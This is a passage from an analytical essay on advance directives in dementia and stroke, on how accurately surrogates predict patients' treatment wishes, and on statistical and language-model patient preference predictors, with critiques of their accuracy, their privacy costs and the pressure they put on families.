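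Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argued in *Deciding for Others* (1990) that a directive could keep its force even if the earlier Margo no longer existed. If her successor is a person, that person's rights prevent anyone else, including the earlier Margo, from running her life. If the successor is not a person, the earlier Margo has "something like a property right" over what happens to the successor, comparable to the right to decide what happens to one's corpse. Margo's treatment would therefore depend on whether she still counts as a person. She greets visitors and chooses her paints, which gives her a fair claim to be one. Even if she weren't, the comparison to a corpse is weak, because a corpse can't enjoy music or be harmed by pneumonia.

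Jeff McMahan accepts that Margo is the same individual but doubts that this settles how much the earlier Margo should care about the later one. In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), he argues that self-interested concern should weaken as psychological ties weaken. You have strong reason to worry about pain you will feel tomorrow, but less reason to worry about pain you will feel after losing nearly all your memories and character. The earlier and later Margo therefore have partly separate interests. McMahan sides with the earlier Margo because she was rational and autonomous and her interests belong to the longer, more unified part of the life. He also thinks that a severely demented patient has no strong interest in continuing to live.

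This conclusion fits poorly with the premise about weakened concern. If the earlier Margo has little reason to care what happens to the later one, she loses little when doctors treat the later Margo's pneumonia. Hawkins notes that the account of separate interests, taken alone, favours treatment. McMahan reaches the opposite answer only by adding a view about what makes a good ending to a life.

DeGrazia's reply, in *Human Identity and Bioethics* (2005), restores some of the earlier self's authority. If Margo saw a future with dementia as a real stage in her own life story, she had good reason to care about it despite the weak psychological ties, and her directive deserves more weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a person can't create a rational self-interest in someone's future just by including it in her own life story. DeGrazia's view also has the awkward result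 that people would weaken such directives by explaining them, as they often do, with "that wouldn't be me any more".

### Ana after her stroke

At moment (d), Ana's surrogate has to weigh her early refusal, her later wish to continue and her request to stop. Suppose since the stroke she has recognised her son and hummed along to the radio during dialysis, but can't follow an explanation of what the machine does. Under each position, the surrogate would look to different facts about her.

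| Position | What the surrogate has to find out | What probably follows for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Dworkin | Did she make a capable decision about dialysis after a stroke? | She didn't, so the surrogate asks what fits the values of her whole life |
| Dresser | What is her life like now? | Continue while she enjoys it and tolerates the sessions |
| Jaworska | What does she still value? | Continue if she still cares about her son and dialysis gives her time with him |
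| Shiffrin | What does she choose from day to day? | Continue if she cooperates; repeated resistance counts against it |
| Buchanan and Brock | Has a different individual taken her place? | She hasn't changed that much, so their special property right doesn't arise |
| McMahan | How much of her memory and character survives? | Enough that her earlier values still matter a good deal |
| DeGrazia | Did she see life after a stroke as part of her own story? | If so, what she said about such a life gains weight |
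| Vogelstein | Which of her capable desires does she still have? | Her wish to continue may have survived; her wish never to start had already gone |

Ana's original refusal carries little weight on nearly all of these views. Even Dworkin, the strongest defender of earlier decisions, says that they bind only if the person didn't change her mind while capable, and Ana did change hers. He also requires that the patient actually made a decision with her present circumstances in mind; it isn't enough that refusing treatment would suit her character. Ana never said anything about dialysis after a stroke, so precedent autonomy in this strict sense doesn't settle her case.

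Her request to stop is harder to set aside. If she had capacity when she made it, it still counts even though she made it in a bad week, since Dworkin regards even some lapses from settled convictions as exercises of autonomy. But if nobody established whether she was refusing one session or all future treatment, the surrogate can't treat it as a considered decision to die.

Carter usefully suggests looking at the reasons behind an instruction. If Margo had refused resuscitation because she didn't want to live with dementia, her present contentment would undermine that reason. If she had also refused it because it was likely to break her ribs and unlikely to work, that reason would still apply. Similarly, if Ana asked to stop because of cramps that her doctors have since relieved, her request is weak evidence of what she wants now. If she said that she never wanted to depend on others for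 washing and eating, the stroke makes that reason more relevant than before. The surrogate has reason to continue for now, with a date for review, and to stop if Ana is persistently distressed or if it emerges that she had a reason that still applies.

### The Dutch euthanasia case

Margo used her directive only to refuse treatment. Some people with dementia ask in advance for a doctor to end their lives, and Dutch law has allowed doctors to act on such written requests since 2002. In 2016 a nursing-home doctor did so for a 74-year-old woman with advanced Alzheimer's disease. In her directive she asked for euthanasia so that she would not have to live in a home for people with dementia, but she also referred to a time when she herself thought it was right. In the home she was often distressed. She sometimes said she wanted to die, and at other times said it was too soon. The doctor put a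 sedative in her coffee without telling her. When the woman moved during the injection that followed, her relatives held her down.

Prosecutors charged the doctor with murder. A court in The Hague acquitted her in 2019, and the Dutch Supreme Court let the acquittal stand on 21 April 2020. It held that a doctor may follow a written euthanasia request after the patient has lost capacity if the request covers that situation and the other legal conditions are met, including unbearable suffering with no prospect of improvement. The doctor must interpret what the patient meant, not just apply the literal words, and must watch for speech or behaviour suggesting that the patient's condition is not the one the patient had in mind. But a patient who can no longer understand the question does not have to confirm the request.

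The ruling is close to Dworkin's view in that an incapable patient's "not yet" doesn't automatically cancel what she wrote earlier. It differs by requiring that she be suffering now, so a contented patient like Margo would not qualify, whatever her directive said.

### Advance requests in Quebec

Quebec passed a law in June 2023 allowing advance requests for medical assistance in dying, and began accepting them on 30 October 2024. The person must already have a serious and incurable illness that will lead to incapacity, such as Alzheimer's. While she is still capable, a professional helps her describe the symptoms that should trigger her request. Before anyone carries out the request, professionals must confirm that she has those symptoms and appears to be suffering unbearably.

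Quebec gives more weight than the Dutch court did to what a patient says at the end. If she refuses assistance in dying, staff must respect her refusal even though she has lost capacity. There is a good reason to treat this differently from an incapable patient's refusal of antibiotics, which doctors may override. Staff who wrongly honour a refusal of assisted dying can reconsider the next week, but they can't reverse a death.

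When the scheme began, Canada's federal Criminal Code still required consent immediately before death, except under a narrow waiver for people who were already near death and had arranged a date. The scheme relied on an assurance from Quebec's prosecution service that it would not charge professionals who followed the provincial law.

### Will and preferences under Article 12

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, requires states to recognize that people with disabilities have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and to give them the support they need to use it. Safeguards must respect the person's "rights, will and preferences". In 2014 the committee that monitors the treaty concluded that states should replace substitute decision-making with supported decision-making, in which others help a person to understand, decide and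 communicate. If nobody can establish what she wants after real efforts, the committee said, those acting for her should use the best interpretation of her will and preferences, not her best interests.

Not all governments accept this reading. When Canada and the Netherlands ratified the convention, both declared that they understood it to permit substitute decisions in appropriate circumstances.

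Article 12 refers to a person's "will and preferences" but doesn't specify which should prevail when they conflict, as they may in Margo's case. The psychiatrist George Szmukler has suggested that a person's will consists of her deeper, more lasting commitments, while her preferences are her current inclinations. On that reading, Margo's directive might express her will, and her enjoyment of life might express her preferences. Someone who agrees with Jaworska could answer that Margo's will has changed as well.

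Article 12 is more helpful for Ana. A stroke can damage speech but leave much of a person's understanding intact, so staff may mistake difficulty communicating for an inability to decide. A speech therapist could try pictures, short questions and yes-or-no cards at the time of day when Ana is most alert, and repeat them on other days. If she shows that she understands what stopping dialysis would mean and gives a steady answer, she can make this decision herself, and her surrogate no longer has to choose between her earlier wishes.

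## How well human surrogates know what a patient wants

If Ana doesn't recover enough to decide for herself, her surrogate has to work out what she would choose. This is common. In the United States, at least 70% of deaths in intensive care follow a decision to withhold or withdraw life-sustaining treatment, and only about 5% of patients can make that decision themselves, according to *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*. Substituted judgment assumes that surrogates know what the patient would have wanted. When researchers test this assumption, surrogates are right about two-thirds of the time.

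### Where the 68% figure comes from

The usual estimate is that surrogates correctly predict what a patient would want 68% of the time. It comes from *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz and colleagues, 2006), a review of 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Researchers described a situation in which the patient could not decide, such as a coma after a major stroke. They asked the patient whether she would want a treatment such as ventilation or cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), and separately asked the surrogate to predict her answer. The studies used 151 scenarios and produced 19,526 pairs of answers. More than 90% of the scenarios involved treatment the patient would need to stay alive.

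All the cases were hypothetical because the ideal test is impossible. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* explains that this test would compare the surrogate's decision with what the patient wants while she is incapacitated, which nobody can find out. The 68% therefore measures how well surrogates predict a capable person's answers to a questionnaire, not how often they make the right decision in a hospital.

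A raw percentage can also make surrogates look better informed than they are. Another study called *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* asked 200 pairs of patients and surrogates about a stroke drug that dissolves blood clots. They agreed in 96% of cases. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, and 97.5% of the surrogates predicted that they would, so answers paired at random would have agreed 95.1% of the time (0.975² + 0.025²). A statistic called kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here it is (0.960 − 0.951) ÷ (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Five patients would have refused the drug, and only one of their five surrogates predicted this.

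### Newer estimates

Surrogates do not seem to have become much more accurate since 2006. Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024), in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, reviewed 34 articles and found a median accuracy of 71%, with about half of the results between 64% and 75%. Some of the studies are old enough to have been in the 2006 review, so the two figures are not fully independent. Accuracy varied widely, and in Dening's study of 60 pairs, surrogates averaged only 39%. They did best when predicting what the patient would want in her current health (51%) and worse for a severe stroke or coma (36%) and for cancer (30%).

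Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, compared the answers of 667 people aged 50 or over in Switzerland with those of their partners. When asked whether their partner would want CPR in their current health, 27.3% answered incorrectly. More than 80% thought they knew their partner's wishes about treatment rather well or very well. People who felt they knew very well scored higher, but only by about half a correct answer out of three.

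Participants did better when asked whether their partner would forgo life-prolonging treatment after losing capacity with little hope of regaining it, with 81% answering correctly. But about 95% of the people in the study said they would forgo it, so a stranger who gave that answer for everyone would have been right more often than the partners. This is one reason researchers have tried predicting patients' choices statistically.

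Ana's surrogate might do even worse. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study of African-American dialysis patients in which 60% of surrogates were unsure how the patient would feel about continuing life-sustaining treatment. Only 35% of patient-surrogate pairs agreed on the goals of end-of-life care, and surrogates' confidence was only weakly related to whether they agreed with the patient.

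### Surrogates' own wishes

Surrogates often assume that patients want what the surrogates would want for themselves. Nicholas, Langa and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Surrogates Make Treatment Decisions for Patients with Dementia?*, asked 1,445 American adults whether the spouse of an unconscious 85-year-old in hospital should choose life-extending treatment or comfort care. When the patient had dementia and had left no clear wishes, 51% of respondents who would always want life-extending treatment for themselves recommended it, compared with 11% of those who wanted only comfort care for themselves.

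Relatives' priorities can differ a good deal from patients'. In *End-of-life care values and treatment preferences among Japanese breast cancer patients*, 88% of patients chose independence in daily activities as a priority, compared with 65% of family members. Living longer was a priority for 37% of patients and 52% of family members. Relatives who relied on their own priorities would lean towards more treatment than many of these patients might want.

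Nicholas and others followed the American survey with a larger one, which *JAMA Network Open* published in October 2026. Nearly 6,000 adults each considered two seriously ill, unconscious 85-year-olds, one with dementia and one without. The researchers randomly varied details such as what the patient's advance directive requested. Pieters (2026), in *Study Finds Dementia Influences Decisions About Life-Sustaining Treatment*, gives the share of cases in which respondents recommended life-sustaining treatment:

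| Patient's directive | Patient with dementia | Patient without dementia |
|---|---|---|
| Requested life-sustaining treatment | 41.0% | 66.3% |
| No directive | 15.6% | 38.9% |
| Requested comfort care | 7.6% | 14.4% |

The directive clearly affected what respondents recommended. But when a patient with dementia had asked in writing for life-sustaining treatment, respondents still recommended against it 59% of the time. (Pieters puts the effect of dementia in these cases at about 19 percentage points, but the figures in the table differ by 25. Nineteen is closer to the average across all three rows.) Respondents who wanted life-sustaining treatment for themselves were again more likely to recommend it.

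The researchers consider it possible that people recommended less treatment because they think life with dementia is worse than it is, as healthy people do with many illnesses. However, Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) notes that the descriptions left out the patient's chance of survival, the severity of the dementia and the quality of life before admission, so respondents had to guess at all three. They were also advising a stranger's surrogate in an online survey, and might decide differently for their own mother.

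Experience doesn't reliably correct the bias. In the 2024 paper, respondents who mentioned personal experience of dementia or end-of-life decisions followed a dementia patient's request for life-extending treatment 47% of the time, while other respondents did so 74% of the time. Clayton and colleagues' review includes a 1998 study by Sulmasy of 300 patient-surrogate pairs, in which surrogates with experience of life-sustaining treatments had less than half the odds of correctly predicting what the patient wanted (odds ratio 0.41). Someone who watched her father die on a ventilator may find it harder to believe that her husband would want one.

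The two American surveys also show that a surrogate can know a patient's wishes and still not follow them, since the respondents had read what the directive requested. Some real surrogates do this on principle. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogates, five of whom said they would not use a computer prediction of the patient's wishes because they based their decisions on the patient's best interests. Better information about the patient's wishes would not change their decisions.

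### Knowledge that goes out of date

Surrogates can also be wrong when they accurately remember an old conversation but the patient has since changed her mind. If Ana's surrogate heard her refuse long-term dialysis last year but didn't visit during the three months when she wanted to continue it, the surrogate would wrongly think she still didn't want it.

Suppose a surrogate has an 80% chance of knowing how a patient would have answered a yes-or-no question a year ago, and there is a 20% chance that the patient has changed her answer since. If the two chances are independent, the surrogate has a 68% chance of being right about the patient's present wish. This combines a 64% chance that the surrogate knew the old answer and it hasn't changed (0.8 × 0.8) with a 4% chance that the surrogate was wrong about the old answer but the patient has since switched to the one the surrogate expected (0.2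 × 0.2). These numbers are invented and the match with the review is a coincidence, but they show that a surrogate could listen fairly well and still be right only 68% of the time. In that case, the surrogate would need to talk with the patient again rather than listen more carefully.

Some evidence suggests that surrogates don't keep up with changes in a patient's values. In Reamy's study of 198 pairs of patients with dementia and their relatives, which Clayton and colleagues include, agreement about the patient's values fell by 2.76 points a year on a scale from 50 to 110. The relatives may have missed real changes, but the patients may also have had more trouble answering the questions as their dementia progressed.

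A deeper problem with using patients' answers as the standard is that a surrogate who matches them perfectly will repeat any mistakes patients make about what they would want when ill. A healthy man who says he would refuse a feeding tube after a stroke may be underestimating how well he would adapt. If his wife predicts that he would accept the tube, researchers count her answer as an error, though she might be right about what he would want after the stroke.

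### Do directives and conversations help?

The obvious way to improve surrogates' accuracy is to have patients write down their wishes and discuss them. *Advance directives as acts of communication* (Ditto and colleagues, 2001) tested this with 401 outpatients aged 65 or over and the surrogates they had chosen, mostly spouses and children. The researchers randomly assigned the pairs to five groups. In the control group, surrogates predicted the patient's wishes about four treatments in nine illness scenarios without seeing a directive. In the other four groups, surrogates first read a directive the patient had completed, which covered either specific scenarios or general values. In two of these groups, the pair also discussed the directive.

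None of the four approaches significantly improved the accuracy of surrogates' predictions for any scenario or treatment. But in pairs where the patient had not completed a directive before the study, discussion made people feel that the surrogate understood the patient better, and made them more comfortable.

Other studies are more encouraging. In Sulmasy's 1998 study, surrogates had nearly twice the odds of being right if the patient had talked to them in detail about end-of-life care (odds ratio 1.89). But families who talk about dying probably differ from other families in many ways. Volandes avoided that problem with a randomised trial in which some surrogates watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia. All eight of them predicted correctly, compared with a third of those who only heard a description. The difference is big, and seeing a condition may make it easier to predict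 someone's wishes about it, but the study was tiny and offered only three options for care.

The results of Ditto's trial and the 2026 survey are compatible. The survey's directives addressed the exact decision respondents faced, which real directives often don't.

In *What's Wrong With Advance Care Planning?*, Morrison, Meier and Arnold (2021) argue that planning doesn't improve the care patients receive. They cite a 2018 review of 80 systematic reviews, covering some 1,600 original articles, which found no evidence that planning influenced medical decisions at the end of life, made care more likely to match patients' goals, or improved how patients and families rated that care. *A Revised Approach to Advance Personal Planning* summarises several of their reasons. Surrogates may not know the patient's wishes or may be unable to apply them in a complicated clinical situation. Staff may not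 have the planning document when they need it, and its instructions may be too broad or too specific to use.

Medical records can also misrepresent what a patient wants. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which the orders in medical records matched patients' stated preferences only 30.2% of the time.

Defenders of planning accept that the evidence is disappointing but draw a different conclusion. In *Response to Morrison, Advance Directives/Care Planning*, Montgomery, Hickman and colleagues call planning "unclear, complex, and…right?" and say that the conclusions of Morrison's earlier editorial are faulty. Sudore and Fried want planning to prepare patients and surrogates to make decisions with clinicians when the need arises, instead of having patients make treatment decisions in advance on incomplete information. They would treat directives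 as one source of information among several.

Morrison and colleagues' argument is stronger against forms that patients fill in years ahead and never look at again than against the kind of preparation Sudore and Fried describe, which doesn't depend on a patient's wishes staying the same. But preparation is harder to evaluate, because researchers can't score it by checking whether two questionnaires match.

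### How much leeway patients want to give

Accuracy matters less if the patient wanted the surrogate to use her own judgment. Sehgal and colleagues (1992), in *How Strictly Do Dialysis Patients Want Their Advance Directives Followed?*, asked 150 dialysis patients whether they would want to continue dialysis if they developed advanced Alzheimer's disease. They then asked how much leeway a surrogate should have to override that answer if overriding it was in the patient's best interests. Of these patients, 39% would give no leeway, 19% a little, 11% a lot and 31% complete leeway. Treating every directive as binding, or every directive as advice, would go against the wishes of many of them.

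More recent studies have asked whether patients want to hand over the decision altogether. In *Older patients and intensive care*, 73.1% of the older patients interviewed would rather leave decisions about life-sustaining measures to someone else, and they named doctors and family members equally often. Khaleghparast and colleagues report that over half of the heart failure patients studied preferred a surrogate to decide, particularly in Asian populations. Neither result shows how closely these patients would want a surrogate to follow instructions they had already given. But *Development of a Dementia-Focused End-of-Life Planning Tool* reports that some people with dementia deliberately leave only spoken wishes to avoid limiting their surrogate's options.

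Nobody asked Ana how much leeway she wanted to give her surrogate. If she had said "do what seems right at the time", the surrogate could give more weight to how she is living now. If she had said "do exactly what I told you", the surrogate would still have to decide which of her three statements she meant.

### The burden on surrogates

Making decisions for a patient can harm the surrogate. A 2011 review by David Wendler and Annette Rid of 40 studies with 2,854 surrogates, reported by HealthDay, found that surrogates often suffered emotionally for months afterwards, and sometimes for years. Clayton and colleagues list depression, anxiety and symptoms of trauma among the effects on unprepared surrogates. Meier and colleagues note that surrogates are more distressed and conflicted when they know little about the patient's wishes.

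Planning may therefore help the surrogate even if it doesn't make her predictions more accurate. Ana could have spared her surrogate some guilt by saying she knew her wishes might change and that she would not blame anyone for a hard decision. But the comfort that Ditto and colleagues found has a drawback, because a surrogate who feels sure she understands the patient has less reason to ask again.

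## Predicting a patient's wishes with statistical and language models

Surrogates are right only about two-thirds of the time, so even a crude statistical guess can be about as accurate. Researchers have mainly tried predicting a patient's choice either from what similar people say they would want or from the patient's own words and records. In published tests, both approaches do about as well as human surrogates, or better. But the tests compare each prediction with what a capable person says, usually about an imagined illness, whereas Ana's surrogate has to decide for someone whose wishes have changed twice since she first stated them.

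### Predicting from people like the patient

One early model predicted that each patient would want what most people want. Houts, Smucker and colleagues (2002), in *Predicting Elderly Outpatients' Life-Sustaining Treatment Preferences over Time*, asked older people on three occasions about four treatments in nine illness scenarios. The majority's answer predicted a patient's preferences more accurately than surrogates did at the same time. During the study the majority began refusing treatment in more of the scenarios, so the researchers also tested an updated model. Updating such a model accounts for changes in the group's preferences, but it can't show which individuals have changed their minds.

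*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes another forerunner, which used data on the American public. It ignored age, gender, culture and religion, as well as how invasive a treatment was, although people refuse a breathing tube more readily than tablets. It also couldn't represent a patient who would accept treatment for any chance of a full recovery but would want better odds if she was likely to end up paralysed.

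Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more detailed version in 2014, the patient preference predictor, or P3. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, it would work roughly like this:

1. Researchers survey a large number of people about their background, health, values and relevant experiences, and ask what treatment they would want in various hypothetical situations.
2. They fit a statistical model that relates people's characteristics to their answers.
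3. When a patient loses capacity, someone enters her characteristics and the decision she faces.
4. The model gives the probability that she would choose each option.

Suppose the survey included 200 women much like Ana, and 140 of them would refuse dialysis after a severe stroke. The P3 would estimate about a 70% chance that Ana would refuse. If doctors followed the more likely option for all 200 women, they would be wrong about 60 of them, and the output would not show which ones.

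### The Swiss resuscitation model

Rid and Wendler published their proposal before machine learning was widely used. Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025) built the first machine-learning version in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*. They used survey answers from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether a person would want CPR if their heart and breathing stopped.

They trained three models for different situations. The first used only demographic information, such as age, sex and number of children. The second used the kind of clinical data a hospital is likely to hold, such as smoking and vaccinations. The third added personal information, such as how often people prayed, how lonely they were and how much they minded being a burden. These examples come from an episode of the podcast Code & Cure, *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*.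 The third model is a step towards a personalised predictor, though it still relies on other people's data to infer what a patient's answers imply about their wishes on CPR.

The researchers divided the respondents into five groups, trained each model on four of them and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this until every group had been the test group. This prevents a model from scoring well by memorising answers. The best average accuracy was 70.6%, and all three models did better than the respondents' partners.

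The partners' score was surprisingly low, around 58% according to the podcast. Some partners said they didn't know, and if the researchers counted that as an error, the comparison makes the models look better than it should. Not knowing is different from being wrong, because a partner who admits to not knowing can ask a doctor or a relative, which a confidently wrong partner may not do. In the earlier Swiss study of couples, only 27% of partners gave a wrong answer about CPR.

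The podcast's hosts were surprised that demographics such as age and sex predicted CPR wishes better than people's values did. They put the demographic model's accuracy somewhere above 60%, so the clinical and personal information together added about ten percentage points at most. This suggests that knowing a patient's values may not make predictions much more accurate. But the survey asked about values in general terms, and "I don't want to be a burden" could lead one person to refuse CPR and another to want to recover.

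### Predicting from the patient's own words

In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed the personalised predictor, or P4. Developers start with a large language model, which has learned from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. They then fine-tune it, or train it further, on material from one patient, such as emails, medical records, past treatment decisions, questionnaires and interviews. After the patient loses capacity, someone describes her condition to the model and asks what she would want. The model answers in words and can give reasons as well as a choice.

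Rid and Wendler co-authored the P4 proposal, which partly revises their own idea. In 2026 the group replied to its critics at length in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues). The group had not yet finished a prototype, and much of its case for feasibility came from studies of other kinds of preference.

Earp and colleagues rely most on a study by Park and others, which used two-hour interviews with 1,052 people to build simulated versions of them. The simulations then answered a large American social survey. Earp and colleagues report that the simulations matched people's answers about 85% as often as those people matched their own answers two weeks later. Elsewhere they treat this as 85% accuracy, which they say would be much better than most human surrogates. The simulations' actual accuracy is lower because people didn't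 repeat all their own answers. If people repeated 80% of them, a simulation at 85% of that rate would match only 68%. That would still be impressive across such a wide range of questions, but no better than surrogates usually do on medical ones.

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, adds that Park's simulations relied on giving a language model the whole interview each time it answered, not on fine-tuning. Marchegiani doubts that a fine-tuned model would do as well, and points out that years of emails would be too long for a model to read at once. The length problem may fade as models improve, but the doubt about fine-tuning is more serious because a model given the transcript can look up what the person said.

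In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 some of a person's choices between hypothetical treatments and asked it to predict other choices by the same person. It was right about 70% of the time. In a separate experiment, its accuracy rose from 53% with five example choices to 64% with ten, then levelled off. GPT-4 is now an old model, so a current one might learn more from the same examples.

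More examples don't always improve a language model's predictions, though. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) studied people's moral choices about allocating kidneys and found that language models predicted an individual's choices little or no better after seeing 20 of them. A small neural network trained on the same 20 examples reached 82% accuracy when people had to choose, and 76% when they could also be undecided. The examples evidently contained useful information about each person that the language models did not use. Deciding who else should get a kidney differs from deciding about one's own dialysis, but the result is a good reason to test any P4 against a simpler model trained on the same answers.

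In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) had 15 participants in Singapore train another prototype in person to act as their proxy in advance care planning, and reported 86.7% agreement with the agent. This figure may overstate how accurately the agent predicted participants' first choices. According to Asia Research News' *Speaking for patients who cannot speak for themselves*, in about 12% of cases the agent opposed a participant's first choice and the participant then changed their mind to agree with it. If the 86.7% includes those cases, the agent matched people's first choices only about three-quarters of the time.

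### Twelve patients and their surrogates

In August 2026, Thiha and colleagues reported a test of a P4 prototype, trained on dilemmas, with 12 pairs of patients and surrogates. The prototype predicted the patients' choices correctly 81.7% of the time, compared with 55.0% for surrogates alone and 61.7% for surrogates with assistance.

All three percentages are consistent with 60 predictions, five for each pair, with 49 correct for the model, 33 for unaided surrogates and 37 for assisted ones. If the 60 predictions were independent, the model's true accuracy would probably be between about 72% and 91%. But predictions for the same patient tend to be right or wrong together, because a patient with firm and simple views may be easier to predict on all five questions than one who is torn. In the extreme case, where each patient's five answers were all predicted correctly or all predicted incorrectly,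 the study would provide only as much information as 12 independent predictions, and the range would widen to between about 60% and nearly 100%.

The gap between the model and the surrogates is 16 predictions and needs similar caution. Three surrogates would account for 12 of those if each got all five predictions wrong and the model got four of the same five right. These surrogates were also less accurate than those in most larger studies, which makes the model look better by comparison.

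A study of 12 pairs can show that the method works well enough to justify a larger trial. Researchers would need about 230 independent predictions, ideally each for a different patient, to estimate its accuracy to within five percentage points. They would need more to measure the model's accuracy for people with unusual views or particular illnesses.

The 61.7% may be the most interesting figure. If the assistance included the model's predictions, surrogates could have scored 81.7% by copying them, yet they gained only about four correct answers. So we can't infer from a predictor's accuracy how accurate decisions will be once families use it. Perhaps the surrogates didn't trust the model or felt that the decision ought to be theirs.

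### Whether it is the wrong kind of evidence

Suppose a P3 predicts Ana's choice correctly because women of her age and education usually make it. Some critics say this still wouldn't respect her, because her age and education aren't her reasons for the choice. Sharadin, in *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, compares such a prediction to sentencing an offender by the reoffending rate of his racial group. Even if that rate were accurate, a judge should consider the offender as an individual.

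The P4 is meant to answer this objection by using evidence about the individual. Marchegiani argues that it fails to, and puts the argument as a dilemma:

1. Either the patient's messages and records contain evidence of what she would want, or they don't.
2. If they do, her family and doctors would do better to read that evidence themselves, so the P4 is unnecessary.
3. If they don't, the model fills the gap with patterns from its general training, so the P4 is really a P3 that sounds like the patient.

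The second horn is more worrying in practice. Marchegiani imagines a model that has learned that people who order Chinese food and watch horror films tend to refuse life support after severe brain damage. The model could apply this correlation to a patient without anyone noticing, and express the prediction in her own turns of phrase. Her family would find that harder to doubt than a table of percentages. With a P3, it is at least obvious that the prediction is based on other people.

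The first horn is less convincing, because evidence often comes in small pieces. A woman may never have mentioned feeding tubes, but over ten years she might have complained about a hospital stay, praised an uncle who refused chemotherapy and insisted on driving at 84. None of this establishes what she would decide, but a model might combine such hints better than her daughter would, and researchers can test whether it does. Marchegiani proposes that software find the original statements and families weigh them, but families aren't very good at weighing them either.

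Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement* that even if statistics about other people have no place in substituted judgment, predictors could make best-interests decisions, which are common in intensive care, more accurate, consistent and quick. This seems right. When nobody knows what an unconscious man cared about, what similar patients want is reasonable evidence of what would be good for him, and no one has to pretend that the decision is his own. But this use also suggests training the predictor on different data, from people who live with the condition, since healthy people tend to think it is worse than it is.

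### Whether a model has to understand her reasons

Georg Starke and Ralf Jox criticised the P4 in 2024, before helping to build the Swiss model. They argued that a model could predict a patient's wishes correctly without respecting her autonomy, because respecting autonomy means understanding her reasons, which takes a relationship with her and knowledge of her life.

Earp and colleagues reply that knowing what someone wants is useful even if we don't know why. If Grandpa wants no treatment when he is in a coma with less than a 25% chance of recovering his faculties, his family can respect that without an explanation. They add that a P4 could also give reasons, which people could check. In their example, it cites a June 1990 email from a man called John, who wrote that he would never want to be kept alive unable to communicate, as had happened to a friend's father after a stroke.

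The email would help John's family because John wrote it, and they could read it without any prediction, as Marchegiani says. A reason that the model composes itself is worth less, because it may have little to do with how the model arrived at its answer. Knowing a patient's own reason can also show that a refusal may no longer hold, which a prediction alone can't do. For example, Ana might have refused dialysis because she thought she could never travel again, and then it turns out that she can.

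Starke and Jox also worried that a P4 would fall back on the most common view in its general training data when a patient holds the opposite one. Earp and colleagues treat this as a technical problem, since developers can choose how strongly fine-tuning changes a model. They may be right, but researchers can't tell from overall accuracy whether developers have solved it. Like the surrogates asked about the stroke drug, a model can score well while missing most of the people who would refuse. Researchers should report accuracy separately for people who disagree with the majority, since these people have the most to lose from a bad prediction.

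Sharadin's first technical doubt is that training a language model to predict text does not guarantee that it can predict preferences, any more than training a model to predict the weather does. The second is that its answers may depend on the politeness or word choice of the question. The weather comparison goes too far, because people write about illness and treatment, and GPT-4's 70% shows that a language model can pick up something about preferences. Sensitivity to wording is a real obstacle, because two doctors who describe the same patient differently should not get different answers about whether she would want to live. Earp and colleagues propose testing prompts in advance and letting staff choose only from the tested ones. They observe that the wording of a question sways people too.

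### Pressure on families

A numerical prediction can be hard to dispute. If a P4 predicts an 82% chance that a woman would refuse a ventilator, her husband may feel that he needs proof before he can disagree. Critics fear that this would push relatives aside and make doctors more paternalistic.

Earp and colleagues answer that families should be able to decline to see the prediction, unless the patient is known to have wanted it used. Families who do see it should get counselling about what it means, and people should remain responsible for the decision. Earp and colleagues also think that disagreeing with the prediction could be useful. If the model predicts that a woman would refuse treatment but her son wants it to continue, he might realise, when he tries to explain why, that he can't face losing her.

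Earp and colleagues quote an anonymous reviewer who doubted that using the tool would stay optional in practice. Once a hospital has one, surrogates may feel obliged to use it, especially if staff are upset by decisions that seem to go against the patient's wishes. Earp and colleagues accept this risk and suggest starting with small studies that measure the pressure people feel. Thiha and colleagues' result may point to the opposite problem, that surrogates would largely ignore good advice. But no one's life depended on the answers in that study, and people might defer much more at a bedside with a doctor waiting.

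A prediction can do harm even when nobody feels obliged to follow it. A wife who is sure she knows what her husband wanted takes some comfort in that when she decides for him. If the model wrongly disagrees with her, she loses that comfort without any benefit. This harm doesn't arise for patients with no family or friends, and Earp and colleagues think the P4 could help these patients most. These patients are also the least able to object if a hospital uses it carelessly.

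Other objections concern privacy and cost. A P4 might need access to private messages that the patient never meant her doctors or children to see, so Earp and colleagues want advance consent for each kind of data where possible, and suggest running the model on local computers. Heidi Mertes compares the project to an elaborate detour, since hospitals could just encourage advance directives. Sharadin would require a directive from people who receive publicly subsidised non-emergency care. Earp and colleagues reply that decades of campaigning for directives have had limited success. They like Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style's suggestion that a P4 could draft a directive while the patient is still capable. That seems a much safer use, because she can read the draft and correct it.

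### Which wish the model should predict

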